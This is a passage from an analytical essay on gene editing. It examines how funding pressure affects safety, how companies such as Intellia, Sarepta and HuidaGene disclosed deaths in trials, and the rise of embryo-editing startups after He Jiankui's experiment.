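The clearest evidence that financial pressure hurts people comes from ordinary workplaces. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the listed companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least one day were 6.5% higher.

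Debt and injuries could both result from bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three outside events that changed companies' cash flow. These were a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and swings in the oil price. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would cut a company's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The three events affected largely different companies, which makes a coincidence less likely, but Cohn and Wardlaw do not claim to have ruled out every other cause.

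Their explanation is that managers who need cash cut safety spending first because its benefits come slowly and the accidents it prevents are hard to see. This fits gene editing well, because an extra year spent looking for large deletions has the same disadvantages.

The evidence is weaker for cash holdings, the measure most like a startup's runway. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Those companies may have run safer workplaces all along. An earlier, smaller study even found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules.

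Pressure from lenders also seems to affect safety. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the cost-cutting that follows to more injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees. Venture investors also have power over a company that needs cash, but the comparison is imperfect because they profit from a huge success, while lenders mainly want their loans repaid.

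Companies' financial problems can also harm their customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with heavy debts or a high risk of financial failure were more likely to recall products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. They also used two outside shocks to companies' cash flow to test whether finances were the cause.

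The companies in these studies were all selling something, and most had no regulator approving each decision in advance. Gene-editing companies usually have little debt, no sales and an FDA review of their safety data before they treat the first patient. The studies make it plausible that a company short of cash would cut safety work, especially work the FDA has not asked for, but they don't show how much of this the FDA's review would prevent.

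A direct test would compare injuries in gene-editing trials at well-funded companies and at companies short of cash. If serious injuries affected 2% of patients at the well-funded companies and 4% at the others, researchers would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and many gene-editing trials enrol a few dozen. Comparing conduct would be more practical, for instance how long each company monitored its test animals or how quickly it reported a bad liver test. Much of that information is in private files at the companies and the FDA.

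### The slump after 2021

The fall in venture funding after 2021 put the critics' prediction to a rough test. Gene-editing companies responded mostly by doing less.

Tome Biosciences is the best-known failure. The company, based near Boston, launched publicly in December 2023 with more than $200 million and a method for inserting long stretches of DNA. Banas and Kmiec (2025) say in *Biotech investors* that it spent all of the money in less than a year. It closed without treating a patient. Banas and Kmiec count at least half a dozen other CRISPR startups that laid off staff or shrank over the following months.

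Companies with patients in trials also cut back. In December 2024 Editas gave up its sickle cell treatment after failing to find a partner to pay for the rest of its development, and said it would dismiss about 65% of its staff. In May 2025 Prime Medicine reported that the first person to receive a prime-edited treatment, for a rare immune disorder, had responded well, and on the same day it put the programme aside to save money.

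The same thing happened in earlier downturns. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* finds that companies mostly suspend drugs in early development, when outsiders know least about them and money is hardest to raise. One company dropped a cancer drug in 2009 because it could not easily raise more money. If gene-editing companies do the same, a funding shortage would mainly reduce the number of first trials, which would spare volunteers some risks but deprive patients of some treatments that would have worked.

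The evidence for this is lopsided, though, because companies usually announce when they abandon a programme but not when they shorten an animal study. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the surviving programmes got the same care as before. However, the two most prominent safety scares in gene-editing trials, at Verve in 2024 and Intellia in 2025, happened at companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank.

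The slump also puts long-term patient follow-up at risk. Patients who received the Editas treatment still need years of monitoring, but the company has far fewer people to do it and no prospect of selling the product. Regulators could require companies to set aside money for follow-up before treating the first patient, as some governments require mine owners to do for site cleanup.

Banas and Kmiec blame investors for the whole cycle. They run research at the Gene Editing Institute, part of a Delaware hospital group, and argue that venture funds crowd into similar companies, chase spectacular cures and pass over modest projects. They would prefer to start with injections straight into tumours, where imprecise editing matters less. Their institute works on this approach, so they have an interest in redirecting the money. Their complaint is more about waste than danger, but both their argument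 and the cancer-drug data suggest that plentiful money can carry a weak project further than it should go.

### Editing without venture money

The treatment of KJ Muldoon shows that gene editing can be done without a venture-backed company in charge. KJ was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, a liver enzyme that the body needs to dispose of ammonia. About half of babies with the condition die in early infancy. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Kiran Musunuru of the University of Pennsylvania led a team that designed a base editor for his particular mutation and packed it in lipid nanoparticles. He received the first of three doses in February 2025, at about six months old.

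The NIH paid for much of the work, and commercial suppliers contributed materials and labour. The team tested the editor in mice and monkeys, searched for off-target edits and began with a low dose. The FDA allowed the treatment within a week of the application. KJ could later eat more protein with less medicine, and he went home that June.

KJ and Gelsinger had disorders of the same chemical pathway, and both received experimental treatments aimed at the liver in the same city. The doctors in 1999 chose Gelsinger, a fairly healthy adult who could consent but had little to gain. KJ was a baby who might have died without help when doctors treated him in 2025. He could not consent, so his parents had to make the kind of decision that the earlier team had wanted to spare parents.

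The team worked faster than almost any company because KJ might have died or suffered brain damage while waiting. Its deadline came from the disease, not from money running out, and KJ both bore the risk of haste and stood to benefit from it. In a company's first trial, the person who bears that risk is often not the one who stands to benefit, since a quick result helps the shareholders whether or not it helps the volunteer.

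One child's recovery cannot establish a safety record. Academic teams also have rewards to protect. James Wilson wrote that scientists need their colleagues' recognition to win grants and promotion, and that he found it hard to separate this motive from the financial one. Any team that tries to repeat Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas's success will know that it brought them worldwide attention.

Paying for more such treatments is the harder problem. Bloomberg Law's *Gene Editing Superstars Team Up for Cheaper Rare Disease Cures* (2025) reports that a treatment made from scratch for one person can cost more than $3 million, which no investor could expect to recover. David Liu, who led the invention of base and prime editing, and several colleagues propose that patients, hospitals, scientists, drug companies and manufacturers share each step to make the process cheaper and faster. In November 2025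 the FDA's leaders outlined how success in several patients with custom-made treatments could support approval of the underlying method.

Sharing the work could make treatment safer as well as cheaper. If twenty children receive the same nanoparticle with different guide RNAs, doctors can pool what they learn about liver reactions, whereas rival companies have reason to keep such results to themselves. The off-target risk would still differ from child to child, because it depends on the guide RNA.

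## What companies disclose when a gene-editing product goes wrong

Doctors can learn from liver reactions in other doctors' patients only if somebody reports them. In the US, a company whose treatment seems to have killed a trial patient must tell the FDA within a week, but no law sets a similar deadline for telling the public. The public has sometimes heard within days, but after two recent deaths in China it took a year or more, and reporters found out before the developers said anything.

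### Who must tell whom

The doctor running a trial must report a serious side effect to the company immediately. The company then decides whether the event was unexpected, meaning the trial's documents had not warned of it, and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the treatment caused it. If both are true, the company must tell the FDA and every doctor testing the product. It has 15 calendar days from deciding that the event qualifies, or seven days from first hearing of it if the patient died or nearly died. The 15-day limit also covers animal results that suggest a significant risk to people, such as the monkey deaths that James Wilson's team planned to put in an annual report.

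If a patient dies of liver failure on 20 March and the hospital phones the company that day, the FDA must have the company's report by 27 March. If the company instead blames the patient's existing heart disease, the seven-day rule does not apply and the company can report the death in its yearly summary. The company is therefore the first to judge whether its own product was to blame, although the FDA can ask for the records and disagree.

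The FDA keeps these reports confidential. Federal rules stop it from even confirming that a trial application exists unless the company has already made the trial public. This protects companies from rivals, who could learn a lot from an application about how to make the product. But it also means that when the FDA puts a trial on hold, the public normally finds out only if the company announces it. Once a product is on the market, the FDA does post reports of its side effects in a public database.

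The US was once more open about the safety of genetic medicine. In January 2001, after Jesse Gelsinger's death, the FDA proposed publishing safety information from gene-therapy trials, but it never adopted the rule. For years the NIH partly made up for this by collecting reports of side effects and discussing unusual trials at public meetings. The NIH stopped in 2019 because the FDA was already doing this work, though the FDA does it in private.

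Trial registries don't always reveal what went wrong either. A 2007 law requires companies to list most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and to post results later, including deaths. It exempts phase 1 trials. It does cover trials that combine phases 1 and 2, but a company can delay posting the results while it seeks approval. Many companies register phase 1 trials anyway, because leading medical journals refuse to publish unregistered ones, but the entries may contain little information. SCGE's *An Open-label, Multidose Dose-escalation Study* reproduces the record for one Chinese trial in which a child died. The record lists the trial as completed, with four participants and no posted results.

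### What investors must hear

Investors in listed companies have stronger rights to information than patients do. A key test in US securities law is whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that reports of side effects can be material even when there are too few to be statistically significant.

A company does not have to announce every material fact at once. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that silence alone is not fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can be. A company that praises its trial while hiding a death is therefore at greater legal risk than one that says nothing. Quarterly reports and stock-exchange rules that call for prompt release of important news limit how long a company can stay silent.

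To decide whether an uncertain event is material to investors, courts weigh its probability against its size. If a company is worth $2 billion, nearly all of it from one liver treatment, and a patient's death creates a 25% chance of ending the programme, the expected loss is about $500 million. That is a quarter of the company's value, so the death is plainly material. If a drug maker worth $500 billion owned the same programme, the expected loss would be 0.1% of its value, and its lawyers might reasonably advise that investors don't need to know, even though the harm to the patient is the same.

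A private company can meet its duty not to deceive people who are buying its shares with a confidential letter to a few funds.

### Verve and Intellia

Verve Therapeutics, a listed company near Boston, set out to lower cholesterol permanently with a base editor that switches off a gene in the liver. Its first product, VERVE-101, used lipid nanoparticles to deliver the editor. Verve began treating patients in New Zealand and Britain in 2022, but in November that year the FDA put its US trial application on hold. Verve announced the hold within days and later disclosed that the FDA wanted more data on off-target edits outside the liver, on the risk of editing eggs or sperm, and on how strongly the editor acted in human cells compared with animal cells. The FDA lifted the hold in October 2023.

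A few weeks later Verve presented its first results at a heart conference. Investors learned there that one patient had died of cardiac arrest about five weeks after treatment and that another had had a heart attack the day after the infusion. The trial's independent safety board judged the death unrelated to the treatment and the heart attack possibly related. This was a reasonable judgment, since all the patients already had serious heart disease, but Verve's shares fell by more than a third.

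On 2 April 2024 Verve announced that it had stopped enrolling patients. Within four days of the infusion, one person's liver enzymes had risen sharply and their platelets, the cells that help blood clot, had dropped, though both problems cleared up. Verve blamed the nanoparticle carrying the editor and moved to VERVE-102, which carries the same editor in a particle made from a different lipid. A year later it reported no serious side effects from the treatment among the first 14 people to receive VERVE-102. That fits Verve's explanation, but 14 people are too few to settle it. Eli Lilly bought Verve in 2025. Because Lilly is one of the world's largest drug makers, a similar liver reaction today would matter far less to its shareholders than the 2024 reaction did to Verve's.

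Intellia's disclosures about NTLA-2001, its treatment for a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves, came faster still:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | A patient in the larger of two late-stage trials receives the infusion |
| 24 October | Tests show liver injury severe enough to halt the trial under its own rules |
| 27 October | Intellia announces the injury and pauses both trials; its shares fall by more than 40% |
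| 29 October | The FDA places both trials on hold |
| 5 November | The patient dies |
| 6 November | Intellia announces the death |
| January 2026 | The FDA lifts the hold on the smaller trial, in patients with nerve damage |
| March 2026 | The FDA lifts the hold on the larger trial, in patients with heart disease |

Intellia told the public in three days, although it had a great deal to lose. It had little choice, because it was treating hundreds of people at many hospitals, and each hospital needed to know at once why dosing had stopped. In May 2025 the company had also disclosed that another patient in the larger trial had very high liver enzymes, without symptoms, and it had kept enrolling. Investors and patients who read that filing had five months' warning of the kind of injury that later killed someone, although that patient recovered and nobody could have known from one case that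 a death would follow.

Intellia is now close to selling a different product, lonvo-z, which switches off a liver gene to prevent the dangerous swelling attacks of hereditary angioedema. It cut attacks by 87% in its phase 3 trial. Nexithon Technologies' *The First CRISPR Drug That Edits You From the Inside* (2026) reports that the FDA accepted the application on 8 September 2026 and will decide by 10 March 2027. If approved, lonvo-z would be the first CRISPR medicine on the market that edits cells inside the body. The FDA does not plan to hold an advisory committee meeting, where outside experts would question the safety data in public before the decision. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) told investors in August that the trial had been published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so doctors can study the results themselves. However, few people have been treated, and lonvo-z uses the same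 kind of nanoparticle as NTLA-2001.

### The death Sarepta left out

According to BioSpace's *Navigating Deaths During Clinical Trials*, companies handling a death have to respond "with both patients and stockholders in mind". The case of Sarepta Therapeutics, a listed company near Boston, shows how the two groups can receive different information.

Sarepta sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Elevidys adds a gene instead of editing one, but it is delivered by an adeno-associated virus (AAV), which also carries many gene editors. Sarepta announced in March 2025 that a patient had died of liver failure after treatment, and in June that a second had. Both patients were unable to walk before treatment.

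On 16 July Sarepta announced that it would lay off about 500 people, add a stronger warning to Elevidys and stop most of its work on limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a related group of diseases. Its shares rose. The next day reporters revealed that a 51-year-old man had died of liver failure in June, in a small trial of a limb-girdle treatment that used the same type of virus as Elevidys. Sarepta said it had reported the death to the FDA in June. Its managers defended leaving the death out of the announcement, saying it was not material to the changes they were describing.

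Sarepta may well have met its legal deadlines, because the FDA heard about the death within weeks. But investors evidently thought the death was important, since the shares fell by about a third when they found out. Families deciding about Elevidys had the most reason to care, because a third liver failure after treatment with the same virus was evidence about the risk to their sons, even though the man who died had a different disease and Sarepta was abandoning his treatment.

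The first two deaths involved a product already on the market, so Sarepta could expect doctors and the FDA's public database to reveal them. The third happened in a trial, where the FDA's confidentiality rules applied. Within days the agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first, then agreed, and the FDA soon let it resume shipments for boys who could still walk.

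### Bacterial DNA in the hornless cattle

A company can also fail to disclose a problem because it never looked for one. Recombinetics, a private company in Minnesota, edited cattle so that they would not grow horns, which farmers otherwise remove in a painful procedure. Two edited bulls were born in 2015. In 2016 the company's scientists reported sequencing the animals' genomes and finding no unintended changes.

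In 2019 FDA scientists re-examined the sequence data and found bacterial DNA in one of the bulls. Recombinetics had delivered the hornless gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA grown in bacteria. In that bull the whole ring had inserted at the cut site, including genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. When researchers at the University of California, Davis bred from him, four of his six calves inherited the extra DNA. Brazil dropped a plan to raise a herd from the company's animals.

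Recombinetics missed the plasmid because of how it searched. Software for finding off-target edits compares each fragment of an animal's DNA with a standard cow genome. Plasmid DNA comes from bacteria, so its fragments match nothing in that genome and the software sets them aside as noise. The company said it had not looked for plasmid DNA. There is no sign that it hid anything, and the extra DNA probably did the cattle no harm, but the company told the public the edit was clean years before anyone checked for plasmid DNA.

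The FDA's finding was correct, but the agency had a stake in it. The FDA had claimed the power to review edited animals as it reviews drugs, Recombinetics was fighting that claim, and the finding strengthened the agency's case.

### The 2017 alarm about off-target edits

Company scientists with money at stake have also been right. On 30 May 2017 *Nature Methods* published a short paper on mice whose inherited blindness researchers had corrected with CRISPR. The paper compared the genomes of two edited mice with that of one unedited mouse. It reported more than a thousand small mutations in the edited animals, far more than expected, and attributed them to Cas9.

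Shares in Editas, Intellia and CRISPR Therapeutics dropped. Scientists at the companies attacked the paper's methods, and the shares recovered, according to *Gene Editing Controversy Reminds Us Just How Much Money Influences Science* (Brown, 2017). Observers asked how far to trust a rebuttal from people "who stood to lose the most" from the paper.

Readers could check the critics' argument without having to trust the critics. Two mice from the same colony can share thousands of inherited differences from a third, and the study team had not sequenced the parents to rule this out. The two edited mice also shared most of the supposedly new mutations, and few of the sites resembled the guide RNA's target. Random cutting by Cas9 would be very unlikely to produce the same mutations in both animals, whereas shared ancestry would explain them easily. University scientists with no shares in the companies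 made the same objections. The study team then sequenced more mice and could not confirm its result, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2018.

Four months later, researchers at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain reported the large deletions at the cut site that the standard test had missed. The three companies' shares fell again. The companies had been right in 2017, but this time the finding held up and they were wrong.

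### The deaths that surfaced in 2026

In October 2026 the science writer Roxanne Khamsi described three troubling cases in *The Atlantic*. البيان's *وجه آخر للعلاج الجيني.. ماذا تكشف الحالات الأخيرة؟* (2026), an Emirati newspaper's summary of the article, identifies adeno-associated virus (AAV) as their common factor. Two children died in China after receiving gene editors. In Philadelphia, doctors found a brain tumour in a five-year-old boy who had received a gene therapy at 13 months. Part of the virus had inserted itself near a gene linked to the tumour's growth. Surgeons removed the tumour, and it had not returned eight months later.

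Regenxbio, the listed American company that developed the treatment, disclosed the tumour in the ordinary way, announcing it in January 2026 together with an FDA hold. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that in August the FDA halted testing of the company's treatment for Hunter syndrome for the second time that year, after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients.

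The two Chinese deaths came out very differently. Both happened in investigator-initiated trials, which a Chinese hospital can approve without the national drug regulator.

The first case involved a six-year-old girl in Shanghai with a single wrong DNA letter that slowed her development. On 24 March 2025, doctors at Xinhua Hospital infused viruses carrying a base editor into her spinal fluid, and she died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. Her parents had paid $860,000 towards the treatment (Borrell, 2026, *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*). The team, led by the neuroscientist Zilong Qiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published its animal work in *Nature* in February 2026 and mentioned neither the girl's death nor her parents' payment. *Nature* said it had not known about the problems with the trial. The trial's public registry entry had gone more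 than a year without an update.

Jane Qiu (2026) reports in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that a Shanghai government investigation then corroborated the regulatory lapses. The consent form had not warned that the girl could die. The hospital had approved the treatment before it had the toxicology results, which showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys. State media reported in November that the authorities had dismissed two researchers and barred them from government science projects.

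The second child, a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, died in August 2025 after a high dose of HG302, a CRISPR treatment from HuidaGene, a private Shanghai startup. He was the fourth and last participant in the trial. HuidaGene confirmed the death on 5 August 2026, after a long investigation by the medical news site STAT. The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026) reports the company's defence that it had notified the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies on time and had sent its analysis to a journal in January. *Cell* published the paper in October.

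According to ChinaTechNews' *Second death in Chinese clinical trial rekindles debate on safety* (2026), Alvin Luk, then HuidaGene's chief executive, had presented results from the first two boys at a major American conference in May 2025. The first boy had made only a trace of the missing protein, so the company raised the dose to about 100 trillion viral particles per kilogram of body weight, a level that researchers already regarded as dangerous. Luk later tried to have the company publish the full details of the death, but failed and left, according to 许 (2026) in *半月内两起儿童基因编辑试验死亡事件曝光，业内警示*, a report for a Chinese business newspaper. Luk was a hired chief executive, and critics of founder control would predict this kind of failure, although nobody has published who held the votes at HuidaGene.

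The silence about the girl's death may have done harm. She died in March, and the boy received his infusion in August. If her doctors had published her death that spring, the hospital treating the boy would have had a second reason to question his dose. The hospital might not have acted on it, because it already had many warnings about high doses of AAV, including Sarepta's announcement that March.

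### Listing, regulator or culture

Two more deaths help distinguish between the possible explanations. Terry Horgan, a 27-year-old with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a CRISPR treatment on 4 October 2022 and died that month. *A 27-year-old with a rare disease has died* (Ungar, 2022) reported that Cure Rare Disease, the nonprofit his brother founded to treat him, had made the death public by the start of November.

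In September 2025, a girl under four died about 65 hours after receiving a gene therapy for a severe brain disorder from Capsida, a private, venture-backed company in California. Capsida suspended the trial, told the FDA and informed the public that month. 虎嗅网's *又一女童基因治疗后死亡，顶刊披露* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the autopsy results that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in December 2026. The therapy's virus had accumulated in the cells lining the girl's blood vessels, which then leaked and made her brain swell, although animals had tolerated twice her dose.

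| Developer | Type | Overseen by | Death | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellia | Listed company | FDA | 5 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | The company |
| Capsida | Private company | FDA | September 2025 | September 2025 | The company |
| Cure Rare Disease | Nonprofit | FDA | October 2022 | By 4 November 2022 | The nonprofit |
| Sarepta (limb-girdle trial) | Listed company | FDA | June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Reporters |
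| HuidaGene | Private company | Hospital | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | The company, after reporters investigated |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University team | University | Hospital | March 2025 | July 2026 | Reporters |

A stock-market listing does not explain the pattern. Capsida disclosed quickly although it had no public shareholders, and Sarepta, which had thousands, was slower. Listing seems to guarantee that companies disclose whatever threatens their share price, as Intellia's liver injury did, but they less reliably disclose a death in a programme they are about to drop. Venture capital does not explain the pattern either, since the longest silence followed a university trial that the patient's parents had helped to fund.

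Oversight by a national regulator better explains how quickly deaths became public. All four deaths under FDA oversight became public within about six weeks, while of the two overseen only by hospital committees, one took roughly a year and the other roughly 16 months. The FDA published none of the four itself, so its influence must be indirect. A company that has reported a death to the agency and stopped its trial has to explain itself to hospitals, ethics committees and waiting families, so it can no longer expect the news to stay private, as a single hospital that has treated one patient can.

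Culture is harder to separate from regulation, because China and the US differ in both. Researchers told Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm, and the founder of a rare-disease group said she knew of other unreported deaths. Xiao Xiao, who co-founded a Chinese gene-therapy company, says that similar trials approved by the national regulator have had no deaths from side effects. That record is weak evidence of safety if people hide deaths.

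American disclosure was not always better. The surge in reports to the NIH after Gelsinger's death suggests that enforcement can change disclosure habits. China's new rules for hospital research, in force since May 2026, will provide stronger evidence if they lead hospitals to publish the next death promptly.

The American record may also look better than it is, because nobody can count the deaths that companies reported to the FDA but never announced. Secrecy in China came to light only because two reporting teams spent months investigating it. If a private American company had one injured patient, the FDA kept the file confidential and no reporter investigated, the case would not appear in the table.

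## Embryo-editing startups, which no US regulator may approve

The deaths in trials that the FDA oversaw became public within about six weeks. The FDA does not oversee startups that hope to create children from edited embryos, because Congress forbids it to consider their trials. These startups are therefore a test of the defenders' prediction that trouble appears where nobody checks the product. There is little evidence so far, since the best-known companies announced themselves in 2025 and none has reported a pregnancy.

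### A ban written into the budget

No federal law makes heritable editing a crime, but a clause of about 100 words in the yearly budget bars the FDA from considering trials that involve edited embryos. People in the field call it the Aderholt Amendment, after the congressman who introduced it. Congress has renewed it every year for about a decade, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

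A company can ordinarily begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. If the application involves a heritable change to an embryo, the clause requires the FDA to treat it as never received, so the 30 days never start. Anyone who put an edited embryo into a womb in the US would be running an unauthorised trial, which federal drug law forbids.

Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money. A separate federal provision bars government funding for research on human embryos, which pushes this work towards investors, although critics of the startups would prefer it to stay in universities under public rules.

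An embryo-editing company can't ask the FDA which tests it expects, as a company that wants to treat adults can, so it chooses its own tests and judges its own results. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2022), a law-review article, finds a solid legal framework for the safety of somatic editing but nothing comparable for embryos.

### Why embryos are harder to edit

The procedure starts with ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A technician injects the editor into the egg with the sperm or soon afterwards, and the embryo then grows for five or six days. Before choosing an embryo to transfer, a clinic can remove a few cells and read their DNA, but removing many would destroy the embryo.

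Mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the intended change, is a serious problem. An editor that is still active after the embryo divides can change one cell and miss its neighbour, or change the two differently. If 10% of an embryo's cells, scattered at random, carry a harmful error and the clinic tests five cells, all five will look normal 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), even if the test never fails. Clinics also usually take the cells from the outer layer, which becomes the placenta, so a clean result is only indirect evidence about the cells that become the child.

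Cutting the DNA adds a second danger. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used Cas9 on embryos made with sperm from men who carried a mutation that causes blindness. The embryos often failed to repair the cut and lost part or all of the chromosome. The research digest *Article Watch, August 2026* (2026) describes Cas9 as unsuitable for embryos for this reason.

In June 2026 Egli's laboratory released a study in which it used base editors on the genes for fetal haemoglobin and on PCSK9, the gene that Verve's treatment switches off in the liver. It did not find the widespread chromosome damage that Cas9 had caused. Scientific American notes that the team chose these genes because scientists already understood them well, not to develop a treatment.

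But the embryos still had off-target edits, unintended changes at the target and mosaicism, and the team found new ways that editing can stop an embryo from developing. The Center for Genetics and Society complains in *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* that these results got less attention than the good news. A few weeks later, Kathy Niakan's group published *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, which used a base editor to disable a single gene. The edited embryos could not form the cells that become the body. This showed that the editor was a good research tool, and how much harm one change in the wrong gene could do.

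Nathan Treff, a co-author of the Columbia study, is chief clinical officer of Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic tests of embryos and has advertised them by promising "a smarter baby". Nucleus plans to pay for the next stage of Egli's research and told the *New York Times* that it hopes to bring such technology into clinics. *Off Target*, from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, criticised the scientists for releasing the work before peer review, because press coverage could make embryo editing look safer than the evidence supports. However, the study reported the faults, so readers could check the optimistic headlines against them.

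### What He Jiankui did

Only one scientist is known to have produced children from edited embryos. In November 2018, He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls. His team had used Cas9 to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but the edit wasn't needed to keep him from infecting them, because clinics can already prevent that by washing the sperm.

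The edits also failed to reproduce the natural variant that protects some people from HIV. Cas9 changed both copies of the gene in one embryo and only one copy in the other, and none of the changes matched the variant. He Jiankui's team had tested a few cells from each embryo and knew most of this before transferring both embryos to the mother's womb.

According to NASW's *Heritable consequences*, He Jiankui forged ethics documents and misled doctors into implanting the embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. A third child was born from the same project. Zimmer (2026) reports that He says all three children are healthy, but that nobody independent has evaluated them.

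Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy and told no authority. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy* discusses a *New Yorker* article that describes support from eminent scientists, while acknowledging that He misled some of the experts he consulted. Reporters at *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project after finding it in a Chinese trial registry, but the twins had already been born. As at Theranos, people with the expertise to object mostly kept their objections private.

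He Jiankui's punishment may have deterred others, but the experiment did not require rare skill. Greely, the Stanford bioethicist, told the Financial Times (*Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026) that hundreds or thousands of scientists could have done it "if they had the money and stupidity to do it". Several startups now have money for embryo editing or have sought it.

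### Four companies

| Company | First public | Money | Control | Stated plan | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | June 2025 | Sought investors in 2025 | Not public | Early trials in Honduras | Reported out of money |
| Manhattan Genomics | August 2025 | Not disclosed | Two founders, who fell out | Prevent inherited disease | Stopped work at the end of 2025 |
| Preventive | October 2025 | About $30 million | Not public | No pregnancy until research shows that editing is safe | Doing research |
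| Origin Genomics | March 2026 | Not disclosed | Founded by Cathy Tie | Research only, in the US | Doing research |

Preventive has the most money of the embryo-editing startups. Lucas Harrington, who trained in Doudna's field and worked with her, founded it in San Francisco. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the family office of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It is a public-benefit corporation, but patients could not enforce its stated purpose. Its advisers include a co-inventor of prime editing and Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University.

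Harrington says that Preventive will not rush. But in November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had privately said they had found a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Katherine Long, one of the reporters, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that Harrington calls this inaccurate. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Talking to a couple would not in itself break the company's promise, but it would be an odd first step for a company that did not yet know whether its method was safe.

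Manhattan Genomics was first called Manhattan Project, after the programme that built the atomic bomb. Its founders were Cathy Tie, who had left university to start a genetics company and later ran a telemedicine startup, and Eriona Hysolli, a former Harvard researcher. Tie said she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions" (Michigan Public, 2025). The company did not name its investors or say how much they had put in. It aimed to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business, according to *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another* (Cross, 2026).

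The founders' partnership lasted about four months. Hysolli said that they split over an entity that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, and Tie called the split a matter of corporate governance. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* calls the causes murky. Nobody has suggested that either founder objected to the other's approach to safety.

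Tie announced Origin Genomics on 19 March 2026. The company says it will work only in the US, under an independent ethics board, and will study how to reduce mosaicism and detect off-target edits. In the same statement, it describes itself as "solely focused on research" but says it intends to offer patients mitochondrial replacement if the law changes. This technique replaces an egg's faulty mitochondria, which carry a little DNA, with a donor's. Tie has also told an interviewer that she wants to offer a broad range of heritable treatments, so the research-only focus seems to be temporary.

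Bootstrap Bio openly aimed to do more than make children healthy. On its website, the company asked why only the tall should have access to tall genes, and only the smart to smart genes. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing* (2025) reported that it was looking for investors about 18 months after its founding. *WIRED* has since reported that the company ran out of money.

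### A market of a dozen births

Embryo editing would have few patients if it were used only to prevent disease. Parents who carry an inherited disorder can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would be the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disorder, as when both parents have sickle cell disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which Undark describes, estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the US.

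Harrington has written that editing might one day cost $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle. If twelve couples a year each paid for three cycles at $5,000 per cycle, the American market would be worth $180,000 a year. Preventive has raised more than 160 times that amount. But IVF produces about 96,000 American babies a year, and if the parents of each baby paid $5,000 for one cycle of editing, the market would be worth $480 million a year.

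A company that needed the larger market would have to sell to parents who already had healthy embryos. Venture funds depend on a few enormous successes, as Broughman and Wansley explain, so they would have reason to push a company to do this.

Some people in the field want to use embryo editing for enhancement. Max Berry, who co-founded a company called Nucleostream, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that couples with no alternative to editing were too rare to matter, and showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". According to Long, Armstrong has talked privately about IVF clinics using a set of technologies to improve children, for instance by making their bones denser. Preventive says that it works only on disease. Tie says the same of Origin in an interview reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*,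 but would not rule out enhancement permanently.

Enhancement is also scientifically much harder. Many genes influence intelligence, each slightly, so changing a few would probably do little while adding a risk of error at every edited site.

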